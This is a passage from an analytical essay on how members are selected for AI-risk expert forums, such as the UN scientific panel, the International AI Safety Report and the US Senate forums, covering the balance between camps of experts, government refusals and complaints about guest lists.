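These figures are lower limits for each camp, and most people cannot be placed in any camp. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* are a few lines long, and many describe technical work compatible with any view of the risks. The three members placed in the AI ethics camp are Ressa, Sonia Livingstone (who studies children's rights) and Rita Orji (who works on equitable AI). A looser rule would add Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of AI ethics, and Aleksandra Korolova, who studies AI's effects on society. Among the Senate session's participants, Casado probably belongs with the sceptics, but his claim that researchers had solved the problem of explaining AI models was not about the likelihood of catastrophe.

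The UN panel has no member known as a sceptic. This makes it more plausible that its report left out the view that loss of control is implausible because few experts who hold it were there to object. The doomsday session had the most even mix of known positions, but it gave rivals the least time to learn from each other. It lasted two hours, while the UN panel's members worked together for months.

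| Forum | Who selects | Companies | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments and international bodies nominate the panel; the chair chooses writers and advisers | 18 reviewed drafts; no senior adviser lists one as an employer | A nominee from the US government; Bender |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | Staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank | OpenAI and Anthropic; Narayanan and Kapoor |
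| International Dialogues | The organisers | A few signatories, from firms such as Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic | Bender, Nelson, Marda, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Senate doomsday session | Schumer and his three co-hosts | Seven of 17 participants came from companies or investment firms | Google and Meta; Bender; Narayanan, who attended another session |

Bender's absence from three of these lists could mean that organisers avoid harsh critics or that she avoids them.

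Some people also sit on several forums. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members had worked on the safety report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts to coordinate the two projects, and doing so probably saves time. But when the two reports agree, it may be partly because some of the same people worked on both.

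The other Senate sessions were mixed too. The Senate AI Working Group's published participant list shows that Tegmark, Nelson and Marc Andreessen all attended the forum on innovation. They hold about as wide a range of views as any three people in the debate, though they shared the time with 18 other participants.

### Refusals, withdrawals and complaints

The best documented refusals come from governments. In February 2026 the United States forced a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay's support. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She was objecting to the UN's role, not to any view of AI risk. Two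 American scientists still joined the panel.

Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 safety report but declined to sign the final one. Its comments may therefore have shaped a text that it did not support.

Ukraine abstained in the UN vote because its delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who, he said, helped to manage a state-owned bank. The panel's only member from Russia, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs his country's commission on AI ethics. Judged by job title alone, he would belong to the AI ethics camp, which shows why job titles are a poor guide to which camp an expert belongs to.

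Critics of the Senate forums complained about the guest list. Tate Ryan-Mosely of *MIT Technology Review* wrote that the first forum heavily favoured technology executives. The German Marshall Fund replied, in effect, that early coverage had concentrated on the famous names and that labour, civil society and academic experts were there too. Russell had the opposite complaint about the doomsday session, telling Miller he was "a little surprised" that senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk. That is understandable, but without them the session would have had few sceptics for him to persuade.

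The calm that Schumer noticed among the doomsday panellists may also say more about whom he invited than about the discussion.

Invited critics can still end up on the margins. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes an AI summit whose organisers promised to democratise AI. They put the panel Nelson spoke on in the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Anyone who judged inclusion by the list of speakers would miss this.

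The most substantial complaint about the UN panel is that it presented a "smoothed broad consensus" where it should have shown disagreement among its members, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They also object that the panel emphasised catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and say this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so at least one of these critics did not oppose it from the start.

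The membership table only weakly supports their second point. Only one member is clearly in the catastrophic-risk camp, fewer than are clearly in the AI ethics camp. But that member is Bengio, a co-chair, and 36 others are not assigned to a camp. If Tucker and colleagues are right, a chair's influence matters more than the number of seats each camp holds. They concede that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the panel's composition or from a considered judgment.

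### Narrow and broad forums

A forum with a narrow range of views can more easily agree on a definite statement, as the signatories of the Beijing red lines did. Such a statement is useful to a government that wants a clear proposal, even if it reveals little about learning between rivals.

Pouget and colleagues warn that covering more topics to win wider support gives a report "more surface area for disagreement" and slows it down. They also point out that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI can frustrate countries that worry more about missing its benefits, so a narrow forum may lose supporters before it starts.

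The Senate roadmap shows how vague a text can become after a broad consultation. After hearing from more than 150 experts in nine forums, the Senate AI Working Group noted that people did not agree on what artificial general intelligence is. It encouraged committees to define it better "in consultation with experts" and to work out how likely and how dangerous it would be. On open models, it asked them to investigate the implications of different ways of releasing a model. The experts had disagreed on these questions. However, the group's four senators wrote the roadmap themselves and may have been vague to keep the support of both parties.

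A broad forum can avoid some of this vagueness by recording disagreements instead of looking for wording broad enough to cover them. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, the British delegate urged its members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their rules. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method explaining how the panel treated minority positions.

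There is also a reasonable case for leaving out people with extreme views. Pattison's survey of climate and energy policy suggests that moderates may learn more readily. The lack of change in participants' views in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk is consistent with this, although it had no group of moderates for comparison. An organiser who has room for 20 people and wants some of them to change their minds could reasonably start by inviting those nearest the middle.

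Moderates may also pass on what they learn. An expert who puts the risk at 60% might dismiss an argument about slow adoption from a sceptic at 1%, but listen to it from a colleague at 30% who shares most of her fears. That would keep narrowing the gap between the camps after the forum ends. But if she decides that her colleague no longer takes the risk seriously enough, the gap will stop narrowing, and she may attack the forum's report from outside, as organised climate sceptics attacked the IPCC's. Sabatier and Weible's advice to include difficult groups that represent many people seems right for a forum whose conclusions must survive such attacks.

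Organisers could show the effect of selection with little effort. They could ask all nominees for their estimates before choosing among them, and later publish the averages for those who joined, those who declined and those who left, provided each group was large enough to keep individual estimates private. The journalist in the example could then have seen that 21 of the 25 points came from who took part.
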